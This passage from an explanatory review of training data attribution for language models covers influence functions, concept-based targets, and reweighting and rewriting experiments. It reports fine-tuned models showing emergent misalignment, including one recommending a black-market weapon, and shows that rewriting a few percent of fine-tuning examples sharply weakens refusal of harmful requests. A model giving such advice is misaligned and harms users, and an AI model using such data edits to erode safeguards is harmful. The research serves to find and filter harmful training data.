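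For every phenomenon in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing the top 60,000 keyword-search matches also lowered accuracy less. The effect was specific to each phenomenon, as removing the sentences selected for one lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

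This is the most convincing result here in favour of influence functions. The test pairs were different from those used for scoring, and the change went in the predicted direction every time. The result also means that a precision of 30% can understate how useful a ranking is. However, Dai and colleagues removed about 2.5% of the data at once, so this is evidence about the group, not about any one sentence.

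### Asking about a concept instead of a reply

The choice of target function can change which texts rank highest, even with the same model and curvature. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that the loss on one reply is often the wrong target. Someone who wants to know why a model gives sinister advice has to pick one example of it, and the scores then also depend on everything else in that example.

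They use the model's internal activations instead. Let a(x) be the activations in one layer for an input x, and let v be a direction in which the activations tend to move when the model behaves in a certain way, such as maliciously. The target function is

f = v · a(x),

and the rest of the influence formula stays the same.

In one query, a fine-tuned model was asked how to get revenge. Its reply recommended a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The most influential groups of training texts were about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food when the target was the loss on this reply, and about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime when the target was the "evil" direction.

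Kowal and colleagues report that the top group under the new target had nearly 2,000 times the influence of the top group under the old one. I wouldn't draw any conclusions from that ratio, because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss, so the ratio depends on the units.

The retraining results are more useful. They fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Removing the examples that scored highest for the concept reduced the bad behaviour more than removing those that scored highest for the loss, across every dataset and both traits they tested.

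Kowal and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which just measures how far each training example's activations point in the direction v. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,160 seconds for influence functions. On a real dataset of conversations, a model trained on the 5% of examples that the method rated safest scored the same for following instructions as one trained on the whole dataset, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. On a dataset of mathematical mistakes, though, the method sometimes failed completely. It is often good enough for filtering data, even though it measures examples before any fine-tuning and doesn't estimate what training on them would do.

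### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

The most direct test of influence scores is to change the weights of training examples and fine-tune again. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* with four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The target function was the log-probability of admitting that a question has no known answer. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest scores and the 2.5% with the lowest, then deleted them or doubled their weight before fine-tuning again.

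The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went the wrong way. Larger or smaller changes in weight didn't help. Luo and colleagues then kept each selected question but replaced its answer with either an admission of ignorance or an attempt to answer, a change whose effects the scores don't predict. This had large effects in the intended directions, larger than those of rewriting random examples.

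They repeated the experiment to test how well models refuse harmful requests. The table gives one model's results on HarmBench, a set of such requests, where a higher score means better refusal. The model scored 0.841 with its original data.

| Change to the selected examples | Highest scores | Lowest scores | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
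| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples lowered the result and doubling the weight of the lowest-scoring examples raised it, the opposite of what should have happened. Deleting the lowest-scoring examples should have raised the result. None of these differences is larger than what random examples produced, so the safest reading is that reweighting had no effect the experiment could detect. Rewriting examples to discourage refusal clearly had an effect, and that effect depended on which examples were rewritten.

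The three-point example shows how the two findings can both be true. With the labels 1, 2 and 5, deleting the middle example does not change the prediction, but rewriting its label from 2 to 5 raises the prediction from 2 to 11/4. Luo and colleagues note that rewriting is not a larger version of the change that influence functions estimate. Its success shows that the scores can be used to find examples relevant to the behaviour, but not that they predict the effect of changing those examples' weights.

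I don't think the failure of reweighting proves that the scores are wrong as rates. The scores estimated changes in the log-probability of chosen replies, whereas the experiment counted how often the model declined to answer. A small shift in probability might not change any answers. Dai and colleagues also found large, consistent effects from removing a similar fraction of the data, though they trained their models from scratch and measured preferences much closer to their target function.

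### How far the methods agree

Methods that measure the same thing should give similar rankings. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models and five fine-tuning datasets. Some methods compared gradients, with or without curvature. Others compared the model's internal activations, the outputs of a separate text-embedding model, or the words in the texts. For each combination of model and dataset, they looked at 1,000 random training documents.

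Gradient methods and embedding methods had almost no rank correlation, so an embedding search, though it takes little compute, is a poor substitute for an influence function. More surprisingly, influence functions also had almost no average rank correlation with plain gradient similarity.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Within a family, the predictions were often more than 75% accurate, even where the rank correlation was low. They suggest that the methods agree on the relative importance of documents but not on the full ranking, and that this could explain why different methods often do equally well in practice.

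There may be a less encouraging explanation. They fitted the relation between the two sets of scores separately for each test input, and the fitted relation could be negative. Two methods that ranked every document in opposite orders would therefore predict each other perfectly. If the two methods' rankings were identical for half the test inputs and reversed for the other half, their average rank correlation would be zero and their predictability 100%. The documents in each pair were drawn at random from the whole set, so it is hard to see how two methods could agree on most pairs for an input and still disagree on the overall ranking.

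Reading the top documents gave some idea of why the families differ. Keyword methods often matched documents on instructions that appeared in many prompts. Gradient and activation methods grouped documents by the kind of response required, sometimes putting refusals of dangerous requests together with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to test the rankings, so their results don't show which method is more accurate when two disagree.
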